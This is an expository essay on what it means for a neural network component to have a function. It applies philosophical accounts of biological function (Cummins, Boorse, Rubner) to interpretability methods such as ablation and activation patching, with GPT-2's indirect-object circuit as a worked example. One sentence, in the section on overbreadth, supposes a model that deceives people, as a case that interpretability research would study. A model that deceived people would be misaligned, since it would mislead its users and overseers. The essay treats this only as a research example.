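# What it means for a neural network component to have a function

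## What does it mean to say that part of a neural network has a function?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers choose the program's layout and a procedure that adjusts the numbers, using many examples, until the program does something useful, such as continuing a text or naming what is in a photograph. Even the people who built the program largely don't know how it does this. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by taking trained networks apart and working out what the parts do. Its researchers call one part a curve detector and another a head that copies names, much as an anatomist calls the heart a pump. Philosophers of biology have argued for about fifty years, without agreeing, over what makes such a statement true of a heart, and the same disagreement applies to networks.

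### The parts of a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A neuron is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum; the result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Most language models also have attention heads. At each position in a text, a head computes how relevant each earlier position is and copies information from the relevant ones to the current one. Neurons and heads both take their input from the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each position, and add their output back into it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every word that could come next.

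Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the words that came next. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this on new batches many thousands of times. Nobody assigns a job to a particular neuron or head during this process.

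Neurons and attention heads are awkward units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A network may store a feature, such as the presence of a vertical edge, as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation spread over many neurons. Directions that are almost at right angles interfere very little, so a layer can hold more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing in the input that the pattern stands for. "Feature direction" is the safer name for the pattern.

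A "component" is anything to which a researcher attributes a role, from a single neuron to a whole circuit. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a specified behaviour. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into components. They think the best division depends on what a researcher wants to explain or control, just as a biologist may study organs for one purpose and cells for another. If they are right, asking what a part is for requires first choosing what to count as a part.

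### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Kästner and Crook use the word this way in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* when they describe networks as approximating target functions. Every neuron has a function in this sense, including neurons in untrained networks and dead neurons, which map every input to zero. Having a function in this sense therefore doesn't imply that a neuron is useful.

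The word "function" can also mean an effect that a part has on the system around it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, uses this sense when it defines the field as a search for components whose activations cause specific behaviours. In this sense, a part has many functions, one for each effect that someone chooses to list.

A part's function can also mean what the part is *for*. Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, uses a corkscrew to show how this differs from having a useful effect on one occasion. A corkscrew wedged under a door functions as a door stop, but keeping doors open is not the function of a corkscrew, because that isn't what corkscrews are supposed to do.

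Few people would confuse a mapping with a purpose, but it is much easier to confuse effects with purposes, and the ordinary language of interpretability makes it easier still. Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into three steps: take it apart, describe the functional role of each component, and test the description. They write that a description of a role can give what causes a component to activate or what happens after it activates, and preferably both.

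The simplest way to study what causes a component to activate is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, but the results can easily mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people found dramatically different meanings in the same direction depending on which data set the examples came from. Researchers can also trace an activation back to the parts of the input that caused it, or build an artificial input that maximizes the activation.

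To measure a component's effects, researchers can translate its output directly into scores for the next word, but this misses any effects it has through later layers. To capture those too, they intervene on the model. For example, they run it on "the capital of France is", swap in an activation recorded on "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the activation carries information that differs between the two prompts. The swap can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation is a blunter intervention that replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input.

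Sharkey and colleagues introduce the methods for studying effects by writing that "the functional role of a component can be described through its downstream effects." Read strictly, this is harmless, because a functional role is then just a set of effects. But "the functional role" is singular and sounds like a job, whereas almost any component has many downstream effects. A researcher has to pick one, and the sentence gives no rule for picking. The researcher then treats the chosen effect as the component's job and the others as side effects or mistakes.

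Calling a neuron a curve "detector" introduces a standard for judging its responses. Suppose that the neuron activates strongly on curves and occasionally on a patch of fur. A researcher who has named it a curve detector will call the response to fur a false alarm. But the neuron's weights and input produce both responses in the same way, and nothing in these causes and effects makes one response correct and the other wrong.

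Testing a description of what a component does also doesn't establish what the component is for. Sharkey and colleagues judge a hypothesis about a component by how well it predicts the network's behaviour, which is a sensible test of a claim about effects. In one of their examples, Cammarata and colleagues replaced parts of a curve detector with simple handmade substitutes. A substitute that does the same work is good evidence that the researchers understood what the original parts do. But an accidental effect can be just as predictable as an effect that the part is for. Anyone who understands how a heart beats can predict the thump as well as the flow of blood. So a researcher could know everything that activates a component, and everything that follows, and still not know what it is for.

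Interpretability may not need the third sense of function for many of its practical goals. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, and a good list of effects may be enough for much of this. But researchers in the field also constantly talk about representation, which does require the third sense. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. This definition has to include what the component is for, because anything that represents can also misrepresent, and a state that merely responds to things could never be wrong. Rubner explains that philosophers of mind have relied on functions to account for such errors. If an internal state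 has the function of carrying information about red surfaces, then it is in a sense wrong when damage to the eye makes it respond only to green ones.

A corkscrew has a purpose because somebody made it to pull corks. People make neural networks too, but what they design is the training procedure. The components of the trained network take on specialised roles that, as Kästner and Crook put it, "programmers do not usually anticipate". They conclude that researchers should study complex AI systems as they would study organisms. Researchers who do this face the biologists' problem of saying what a part is for when nobody designed it.

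### The heart and its two tests

Hearts pump blood and also make a noise. The noise can be useful, since a doctor who hears an irregular beat may diagnose a disease and save the patient's life, but it is very odd to say that the heart is for helping doctors. An account of function should classify pumping as a function of the heart and the helpful noise as an accident. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith traces the name of this requirement, the function–accident distinction, to the philosopher Larry Wright.

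A part's effect can help keep an organism alive and well without being one of the part's functions. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, notes an objection by Frankfurt and Poole to defining functions as effects of this kind. Heart sounds contribute to health and survival because doctors use them, but making those sounds is not a function of the heart.

Suppose that an attention head copies names from earlier in a text, and that its activation also happens to jump whenever a user pastes in a legal contract. Engineers connect the head to an alarm that stops confidential contracts from leaking. The head is now useful to them in the way that the heartbeat is useful to the doctor, and by the same reasoning, catching leaks is not its function. The case is harder when the lucky effect stays inside the network. The same head might, by coincidence, nudge the model towards the right answer on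 a handful of arithmetic problems. This improves the network's own performance, so we need a worked-out account of function to explain why it should count as an accident.

The other test is whether an account of function allows for malfunction. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why a cardiologist describes it as failing. This is the function–malfunction distinction, on which a part can have a function that it is unable to perform. Suppose somebody overwrites half the weights of the name-copying head with random numbers, and it stops copying. An account that respects the distinction must allow us to say that the head has malfunctioned. If a function is simply something a part currently does, we can say only that the head used to do one thing and now does another.

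Philosophers do not all accept both tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) gives them "canonical status" in the debate, along with the demand that functions should explain something, but adds that none of these is universally accepted or a strict condition of adequacy. According to the encyclopedia, Cummins explicitly rejects the demand for an account of malfunction. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, may circulate too little blood to sustain life, and on his approach it lacks the function of circulating blood at that level. Davies and Wouters have argued that malfunction is not an important part of how biologists attribute functions. Sullivan-Bissett replies that an account of mind and language needs malfunction even if biology can do without it. Both positions bear on interpretability,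 since a researcher tracing a circuit can work like a physiologist, while one who reports that a model represents something falsely needs an account of malfunction, as a philosopher of mind does.

### Three accounts, and where each would look

On the causal-role account, which descends from Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. A researcher who holds this view looks at present effects. They choose a capacity of the network, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and find out what an attention head contributes to it. Whether an effect counts as a function or an accident therefore depends on which capacity is being explained. Cummins grants that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong, but he thinks this is because people are usually explaining circulation. If someone were explaining a psychological disposition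 that relied on the steady thump, he writes, the sentence would not even sound odd. He also requires that the part be capable of the activity, so a head that is too damaged to perform it no longer has that function.

On the typicality account, a part's function is a typical way in which parts of its type contribute to a goal of the system containing them. Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, defends a version of it. To find an attention head's function, its supporters would have to ask how similar components, in the same network or in others, usually help. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because that is how hearts typically contribute. Helping with a diagnosis is too unusual a contribution to count. It is fairly clear which other parts are of the same type as a heart and what the organism's goals are, but neither is clear for an attention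 head.

On the selection-history account, a part's function is the past effect for which parts of its kind were reproduced or retained. In *Proper functions*, Millikan treats an organ's function as, roughly, something its ancestors did that helped explain why they proliferated. *Rethinking Functions* (Dong and Piccinini, 2024) contrasts this with a goal-based view, on which functions are regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction, whatever the history. To apply the selection-history account to a network, researchers would have to find out which effects of an attention head led gradient descent to build it up or leave it in place during training. Later damage cannot alter that history, so a broken head could keep its function. This application assumes that gradient descent selects parts in the sense the account needs, which is a separate question.

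These differences reflect a dispute about what a function is meant to explain. Wright and the selection theorists want it to explain why the part is there. Cummins thinks this is a mistake, and gives the example of a stone that falls from a ruined building, lodges upright in an old mosaic and casts a shadow that local people use for centuries to tell the time. He argues that telling the time is the stone's function, even though the stone is not there because it tells the time. In his view, functions explain how a larger system manages to do what it does. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, answers that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use normal-proper functions as well as a more minimal kind, and that neither is the notion Cummins originally defined.

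The two questions call for different evidence when asked about a network. A researcher can learn how a model completes a sentence with the right name by experimenting on the finished weights, but needs the training run itself, or at least copies of the model saved during training, to learn why training produced an attention head that copies names. The methods that Sharkey and colleagues list for describing a component's role, including ablation, all measure what a network does with its current weights.

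## What does removing a component show about its function?

Ablation measures what a network does now, so it is most directly relevant to the causal-role account. Cummins wrote that account with hearts and factories in mind, but a researcher could apply his definition to a circuit almost line by line. Doing so shows which steps of the analysis an ablation supports and which it leaves open.

### Cummins's account, step by step

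Cummins begins with dispositions. Sugar is soluble, meaning that it would dissolve if put in water, and since not everything would, something about sugar must explain this. A general law directly explains some dispositions. For example, a light object released under water rises because the water pushes up on it with a force greater than its weight, and the same law covers anything else put in water. Other dispositions are better explained by breaking the system's capacity into simpler capacities of its parts and showing how the parts, working in an organised way, produce the whole capacity. Cummins thinks that talk of functions belongs to explanations of this second kind.

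Robert Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line. The line can build a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one we cite to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, his function in making one may be a task that contributes nothing to the other.

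Suppose an analysis *A* explains how a system *s* is able to do ψ. Relative to *A*, a part *x* has the function of doing φ if *x* can do φ inside *s*, and if *A* is a proper explanation that relies partly on *x*'s ability to do φ. For example, the heart (*x*) has the function of pumping (φ) relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system (*s*) transports oxygen and waste (ψ). Under this definition, the heart's function doesn't depend on where the heart came from or what other hearts do.

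To apply the definition to a language model, a researcher picks a capacity, such as ending a sentence with the right name. The researcher then works out simpler steps that would together produce it and looks for components able to perform them. If one step is copying a name from earlier in the text and an attention head can do that, then copying is the head's function relative to this analysis. The researcher can next treat copying as the capacity to explain and split it into choosing a position to read from and writing out what is there. They can continue until only multiplication and addition are left.

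Cummins thinks some true analyses don't deserve to be called functional. For example, we can analyse the noise of the circulatory system into the noises of its parts, such as the heart's throb, but this explains very little. On his view, an analysis is worth more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's ability and different in kind from it, so that most of the explanation has to come from how the parts are organised. Computers excited him because parts that store ones and zeros can be organised into a system that solves logic problems. A neural network that produces fluent text by multiplying and adding is a very strong case by the same standard.

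Cummins's standard counts against one common kind of result. Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so researchers can often split the model's final score for a word, at least approximately, into a sum with one term for each head. Saying that a head's function is to add 0.4 to the score is like saying that the heart's function is to add its beat to the sound of the circulation. In both cases the part does a little of what the whole does, and the organisation of the parts explains very little. Cummins says that such cases differ from real functional analyses in degree, so the result has some value, but it shows a function only in a weak sense.

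### What an ablation measures

Researchers put a number on a component's importance with a quantity called the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take from the statistics of cause and effect. They run the network on an input *x*, let the component take its normal value *z*₁, and record some measure *m* of the output. Then they run it again with the component forced to another value, *z*₂, and subtract:

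IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set from outside. In Cummins's terms, the researcher chooses a capacity by choosing *m*, which might be the probability of the right name. The formula has no term for training or for similar components in other networks, so every indirect effect would be the same if somebody had typed in the same weights by hand. An ablation is therefore evidence about causal-role functions, and a researcher who holds one of the other two accounts needs more than an ablation to infer a function from an effect.

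An ablation that changes nothing is much weaker evidence about a component's function than one that changes the output. Cummins argues against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who had analysed a part's function in terms of what the part is necessary for. Cummins points out that the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though it isn't necessary for this while the right one works. He also notes that the two halves of the brain duplicate some of each other's mechanisms. Two attention heads can likewise do the same job, so removing either one may leave the output almost unchanged. A researcher who concludes that neither head has a function is relying on Nagel's view, probably without meaning to. Some networks also compensate for a missing head as they run, which researchers call self-repair.

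### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The formula does not specify the value of *z*₂, and the choice can matter a great deal. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input picked at random. Activation patching also uses a recorded output, but often from an input that the researcher chose because it has a different right answer, as in the swap between France and Italy.

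Suppose a head outputs 4 + *s*, where *s* carries the information that matters and is +1 or −1 equally often. The next unit subtracts 4 and should return *s*. The error is the average squared difference between that unit's output and the true *s*.

| What the researcher does to the head | Head's output | Next unit returns | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 or 5 | *s* | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0 | 1 |
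| Resample ablation | 3 or 5 at random | +1 or −1 at random | 2 |
| Patching from an input with the opposite *s* | 5 instead of 3, or 3 instead of 5 | −*s* | 4 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 | 17 |

Under zero ablation, the next unit returns −4 for every input because it still subtracts the constant 4 that the head no longer supplies. The squared error is 25 when *s* is +1 and 9 when *s* is −1, which averages to 17. Losing the information about *s* accounts for only 1 of this, which is the error under mean ablation. The other 16 is the square of the constant. So about 94% of the head's apparent importance under zero ablation is unrelated to the signal it carries. Resampling gives an error of 2 because removing the true signal adds 1 and putting in a random one adds another 1.

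On Cummins's definition, the head also has the function of supplying the constant only if a proper analysis has to cite it. The next unit does return the wrong number without the constant. But the head adds 4 and the next unit subtracts it, so an engineer could delete both steps without changing anything the network does. An analysis of how the network recovers *s* can mention the constant without treating it as part of what makes the recovery possible. The importance score of 17 mostly measures how wrong the next unit's output gets on an input it never normally receives.

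Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem, because this head never outputs its mean, 4, either. Suppose another unit reads the head, subtracts 4 and squares the result. It returns 1 on every input, so the sign of *s* makes no difference to it. Resampling the head correctly shows no effect on this unit, but mean ablation makes it return 0, an effect that none of the head's real outputs would produce. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) classes activation patching and resample ablation together as "interchange interventions", which set part of the network to a value it would have had on a different input. Each replacement value is therefore realistic, but the combination may not be, since the rest of the network is still responding to the original input.

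*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on real networks by Zhang and Nanda, in which the results of activation patching varied with how the researchers corrupted the input and scored the output. An importance score therefore means little unless researchers report both choices.

### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers still return to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) as a worked example. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measures this ability by how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John".

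The explanation involves 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and detect that the word has already appeared. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply the same information less directly. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry it to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. The remaining two classes fit this explanation less well. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, and backup name movers do most of their copying when researchers ablate the main name movers.

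Wang and colleagues assigned these roles by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the final scores, which gave them the name movers, then for heads that affected the name movers, and so on towards the input. They used path patching, which replaces what one head sends along a particular route and leaves its other routes unchanged. To label the heads, they also checked where each one attended and tested whether a name mover that reads a name raises that name's score. Their ablations replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. This kept whatever the head contributes to every sentence of that form (the equivalent of the constant 4) and removed the information about which name came twice.

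When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the original gap between the two names. But the circuit did less well on completeness. If it contains everything relevant, removing the same few heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. They searched for exceptions and found sets of heads for which the damage was very different, and they acknowledge that their explanation has gaps. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later showed, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that scores like the 87% are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. The 87% therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

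An account of how the heads work together is a far better functional analysis, in Cummins's sense, than a list of contributions to a score. No single head can identify an indirect object. Individual heads detect repetitions, redirect attention or copy, and these abilities produce the right name only because of how the heads are organised.

### Why an effect doesn't fix a role

Ablating an S-inhibition head and ablating a name mover can both shrink the gap between "Mary" and "John". The two heads have very different roles, but their indirect effects might be equal. The formula for the indirect effect contains the component, the input and the measure of the output, but no term for what the component does, which is the φ in Cummins's definition.

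Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and make this distinction one of their principles for research on mechanisms. An intervention can show that changing a component changes the behaviour, but still leave open several accounts of how the component works. As a warning, they cite research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region impairs it only for a while. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so the experimenters are partly seeing how the rest of the brain responds to the sudden change.

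Their remedy is to state the operation the component supposedly performs and derive predictions from it, including about what should *not* change. For example, one could record a head's output on a sentence about Alice and Tom, with the names in the same positions, and patch it into the sentence about Mary and John. If the head copies names, this should push the model towards "Alice". If it only signals to later heads which position to avoid, the answer should stay "Mary", because that position is the same in both sentences. An ordinary ablation would not separate the two hypotheses, since the model should do worse under either one.

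Neuroscientists have struggled with this question for longer. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) discusses experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's hippocampus. Researchers marked the cells that were active while mice explored a new place, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, they froze in fear, though they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the results, including storing the whole memory, storing part of it, and holding an index to a memory stored in the cortex. Later experimenters narrowed the options by switching the region off at different stages. Switching it off during training impaired the mice, but switching it off during the test didn't stop them from remembering.

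Mace attributes the difficulty to experimenters being unable to hold the rest of a brain circuit still while they alter one part, and to there being too many candidate functions. The first is much less of a problem for interpretability researchers. As Geiger and colleagues note, they can observe and alter anything in an artificial network, within the limits of computing power. Path patching gives them the control that Mace finds missing. But better control doesn't reduce the number of candidate functions, so researchers still have to think of the right hypothesis and of an experiment that could distinguish it from its rivals.

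Even unlimited experiments may not narrow the possible descriptions of a network to one. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One part checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if the two checks agree. They then describe the same circuit with different variables. They keep the first check but replace the second with a variable that computes the final answer from all four inputs, which the output simply copies. The first check contributes to the answer in the original description but not in the new one. Each description can be translated into the other without losing information, and every simple intervention on the original has a counterpart in the new description, though sometimes a complicated one. One can reasonably prefer the description in which interventions are simple, but that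 is a further standard that doesn't come from the experimental results alone.

### Too many functions and no broken ones

An account of function should distinguish functions from accidental effects and allow for malfunction. Cummins's account does badly on both, if these are fair tests.

The first complaint is that too many things count as functions, which *Functions and Causal Roles* calls the classic problem of overbreadth. Suppose a model makes the same mistake whenever it adds two long numbers, and researchers trace the mistake to a group of heads that carry the wrong digit. Relative to the model's capacity to make this mistake, the function of those heads is to carry the wrong digit. Cummins's requirement that an analysis be worthwhile rules out trivial cases such as the noise of the circulation. It doesn't rule out this one, because he requires only an intricate mechanism made of simple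 parts, and a mistake can have such a mechanism.

This permissiveness has some merit. Cummins remarks that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, biologists would still say that a function of their wings is to let them fly, because flight needs explaining whether or not it is useful. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a model deceives people needs an account of what each component contributes to the deception, and it wouldn't help to be told that the components have no function because deception is bad. Whether a component's effect counts as a function also depends on which capacity is being explained. The negative name movers hinder the model in naming the indirect object, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they might keep the model from being overconfident, since the loss is high when a confident prediction is wrong. If that's right, lowering the score is a function of these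 components relative to making suitably cautious predictions.

Malfunction is harder to accommodate, since on Cummins's account a part that loses an ability also loses the corresponding function. The same applies to partial damage. A name mover head that used to copy the right name 95% of the time and now does so 60% of the time has lost one capacity and kept a weaker one. Cummins grants in a footnote that people say a safety device's function is to prevent accidents even when it can't prevent them. He thinks they are talking about what a designer intended, and that such intentions have no place in the scientific analysis of brains or societies. He also lists complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions may well differ. With a trained network, it isn't clear that anyone had an intention for the individual head.

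### Do functions depend on what researchers care about?

Functions can look like a matter of taste, since someone has to choose the capacity. Weber (2026) writes in *Causal Role Theories* that Cummins deliberately made functions relative to the interests of the investigation, and that many critics have objected to this in particular. Others accept it, and Rubner names Hardcastle and Craver, along with Cummins, as philosophers whose views make function ascriptions interest-relative. In *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, Craver combined Cummins's analysis with research on mechanisms, so that describing a part's role involves saying where and when it acts and how it fits into a hierarchy. This makes descriptions of roles more exact, but it doesn't settle which capacity of the whole to start from. Craver's later chapter *Functions and Mechanisms* is subtitled "A Perspectivalist View".

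John Searle argued that functions are just causes plus our values, so that if we valued nothing more than glorifying God with thumping noises, the function of the heart would be to thump. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, replies that this confuses the truth of a statement with our reasons for caring about it. He treats a function as a relation between a part, an activity, a system and a goal state, which can be any reasonably stable condition or capacity of the system. "The function of the heart is to pump blood" is incomplete, and so neither true nor false, until someone supplies the goal state. The statement is then true if the system's being in that state depends in the right way on the part's activity, regardless of anyone's interests. If people stopped caring about survival, it would still depend on the heart's pumping.

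Rubner similarly argues that different sciences give the same organ different functions because they start from different capacities, but that this shows only that an organ can have several functions at once. A scientist chooses which capacity to ask about, but not what the organ contributes to it.

Weber and Rubner seem to be right about objectivity, and ablation illustrates this. A researcher can choose to score the output by the gap between two names or by the accuracy of long addition, but once she has chosen, she doesn't control whether the score drops. Their reply also suggests why two researchers might agree on every measurement of a head and still disagree about what it does. If one says that it copies names and the other that it continues repeated patterns, each may have a different capacity in mind, and both can be right. Weber thinks this explains some disagreements among biologists.

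However, this reply makes all the functions objective, including the unwanted ones, without reducing their number. Rubner would limit the list by starting only from capacities that belong to a central project of some science, such as an organism's capacity to maintain itself and reproduce. Interpretability has no such agreed project, and a language model has about as many capacities as there are things people ask of it. If a name-copying head happens to help with a few arithmetic problems, then helping is objectively one of its functions relative to solving them. Someone who follows Cummins can call that help an accident only by switching to a different capacity.

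## Can a component's function be its typical contribution?

On the typicality account, a component's function is what components of its kind usually contribute. If nearly all heads like the name-copying head help by copying names, and only one has ever helped with arithmetic, then copying names is their function and the help with arithmetic is an accident. The account began in the philosophy of medicine, as part of a definition of disease, and philosophers have repaired it several times since.

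### From Boorse to Garson and Piccinini

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, wanted to define disease without relying on anyone's values. He starts from the claim that an organism is goal-directed, meaning that it tends to adjust its behaviour when its surroundings change so that it still reaches the same result. Its goals form a hierarchy, in which cells make compounds that let muscles contract, and contracting muscles let the animal catch prey. Boorse thinks that physiologists put the individual's survival and reproduction at the top. A part's function is what it ultimately contributes to these highest goals. The kidney's function is therefore to eliminate waste, and keeping the bladder full is only a by-product.

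A contribution also has to be typical to count as a function. Boorse imagines a squirrel that catches its tail in a crack and so escapes a car that would have run it over. The tail saved its life, but protection from cars isn't a function of squirrel tails. A part's function depends on how it usually contributes within a reference class, the set of items we compare it with. For Boorse, this class is an age group of one sex of a species. The human lens has the function of focusing light, even though some people have cataracts, because nearly all human lenses help their owners in that way. A disease is then an internal state that lowers some functional ability below the level typical of the class. Human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C, so of these two, only the inability to make insulin is a disease.

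The philosopher Elselijn Kingma criticised this theory in 2010, and Justin Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini revised it in reply. Their main concern was that organs have to work at suitable rates and times. In *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011), they count a situation as appropriate for a function if it is a typical one in which the part contributes to survival or reproduction. A rate is appropriate if it contributes adequately in such a situation, and a part malfunctions if it can't reach an appropriate rate there.

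In that draft, functions were still typical contributions. In the version they published in 2014, Garson and Piccinini replaced typicality with probability. Rubner quotes the new definition, on which doing φ is a function of a part *X* in a reference class if neither of these probabilities is negligible:

- the probability that *X* contributes to survival or inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives)
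- the probability that *X* does so by φ-ing, given that it contributes at all

Rubner argues that this change makes accidental effects count as functions again. Doctors listen to hearts at routine examinations, which suggests that the chance of a useful diagnosis is non-negligible. Helping with diagnoses would therefore be a function of the heart. Rubner acknowledges that Garson and Piccinini could reply by saying more about what "non-negligible" means, but he thinks their definition gives the wrong answer as it stands.

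### Rubner's definitions

Rubner goes back to typicality and defines the other terms more carefully. On his account, a function of parts of type *X* in a system *S* is to φ, relative to a goal *G* and a circumstance *C*, if and only if:

1. *G* is a goal of *S*, and
2. a typical way that parts of type *X* contribute to *G* in *C* is by φ-ing.

For Rubner, a goal is a capacity that a system exercises at some level of organisation, such as an organism's capacity to maintain itself or the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen. A circumstance is a class of situations. In the Arctic, polar bear fur helps the bear by reducing heat loss, but it wouldn't help in this way in the tropics. One part can have different functions in different circumstances. The medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain, ordinarily contributes to breathing by regulating its rate. When something is stuck in the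 mouth, the medulla also contributes to breathing by making the person gag.

Rubner, following the philosopher Isaac Wilhelm, calls a property typical in a reference class if nearly all members of the class have it. The class here contains only the parts of type *X* that are contributing to *G* in *C*.

Contribution takes the most work to define. A part can do the right kind of thing too much or too little, so Rubner specifies two ranges of rates, an appropriate range *R* and an inappropriate range *R*′. A part contributes to *G* in *C* by φ-ing, relative to these ranges, if and only if:

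1. the probability that *S* fulfils *G* would be *v* if the part were to φ at a rate in *R*, and *v*′ if it were to φ at a rate in *R*′, where *v* > *v*′, and
2. there is a causal connection between the part's φ-ing at an appropriate rate and the system's fulfilling *G*, meaning that an intervention on the φ-ing would change the probability of *G*.

For a resting heart, Rubner gives 65 to 74 beats per minute as the appropriate range, with allowances for athletes and others. Circulation is more likely to fail outside that range than within it, so pumping meets the first condition. The thumping noise meets it too, because in real hearts the two always occur together. Only pumping meets the second condition, because circulation would suffer if a heart thumped without pumping, but not if it pumped silently. Nobody could make a human heart do either, but Rubner follows philosophers who accept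 interventions that are merely conceivable.

Rubner also limits *R*′ to inappropriate rates that a part has a non-negligible chance of taking. Without this limit, one could argue that a heart helps the circulation by thumping more quietly than 250 decibels, since a thump that loud might make the heart explode. Hearts thump at roughly 45 to 75 decibels and have practically no chance of thumping loudly enough to do harm. So there are no inappropriate rates to compare with the normal ones, and the volume of the thump contributes nothing.

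### Hearts, sperm and diagnoses

Rubner tests the definition on four hearts at doctors' appointments. One is diseased and makes an odd sound, which leads to a diagnosis that helps to keep its owner alive. The other three are healthy, so listening to them makes no difference to anyone's survival. All four belong to the reference class because they all keep their owners alive by pumping, but only one also contributes by helping with a diagnosis. Helping with diagnoses is therefore an accident, even among hearts at doctors' appointments.

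Rubner requires a circumstance to be distinct from the part whose function is in question. This means that helping with diagnosis can't be made a function of the heart by narrowing the circumstance to appointments at which the patient's heart is audibly diseased, even though nearly all hearts in that circumstance would help with a diagnosis. A heart can't be in the situation of being diseased in the same sense that it can be in a doctor's surgery.

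Sperm pose the opposite problem. Hardly any of them fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is clearly what they are for. Rubner imagines 100 sperm, of which 90 never fertilise anything. Eight each fertilise an egg alone, and the last two fertilise the same egg, which almost never leads to a birth. Eight of the ten that fertilise an egg therefore contribute to reproduction, which he calls "nearly all". That stretches the phrase, but he doesn't need it, because the two that share an egg contribute nothing and so, by his own rule, don't belong in the reference class. All eight that remain contribute by fertilising an egg.

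A network component that rarely does anything can still have a function, because the class leaves out idle members. Suppose that heads of a certain type matter only in texts with nested quotations, perhaps one text in ten thousand, and that nearly all the heads that help there help by closing the correct quotation mark. Closing quotation marks is then their function relative to that circumstance.

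### Applying the definition to a network

Rubner wrote about organic systems, so each of his terms needs a counterpart in a network. Piccinini, by contrast, says in *Teleological Functions* that explaining functions as contributions to goals has the advantage of covering artifacts as well as organisms.

The goal is the hardest term to translate. A finished model with fixed weights doesn't adjust itself to keep its loss low when its surroundings change, so on Boorse's idea of goal-directedness, low loss is at most a goal of the model together with its training procedure. Rubner requires only that the goal be a capacity. Predicting the next word accurately is a capacity of the whole network, and naming the indirect object is a narrower one. For a head inside a circuit, the goal can be the circuit's job, just as Rubner moves down from the circulatory system to the heart and then to its valves.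 But this doesn't tell a researcher which of the network's many capacities to start from. Rubner mentions Piccinini's stricter rule for organisms, which admits only the capacities that make something a living thing, such as surviving and reproducing. By analogy, the goal of a language model would be to predict text, though companies usually train their chatbots to do more.

A circumstance is a class of inputs, such as sentences that mention two names and then repeat one of them. If Rubner's rule carries over, researchers can't define the class by how the head behaves, for example as "the inputs that activate this head most strongly". Those inputs may help researchers guess what the head does, but they would have to test the guess on inputs chosen another way.

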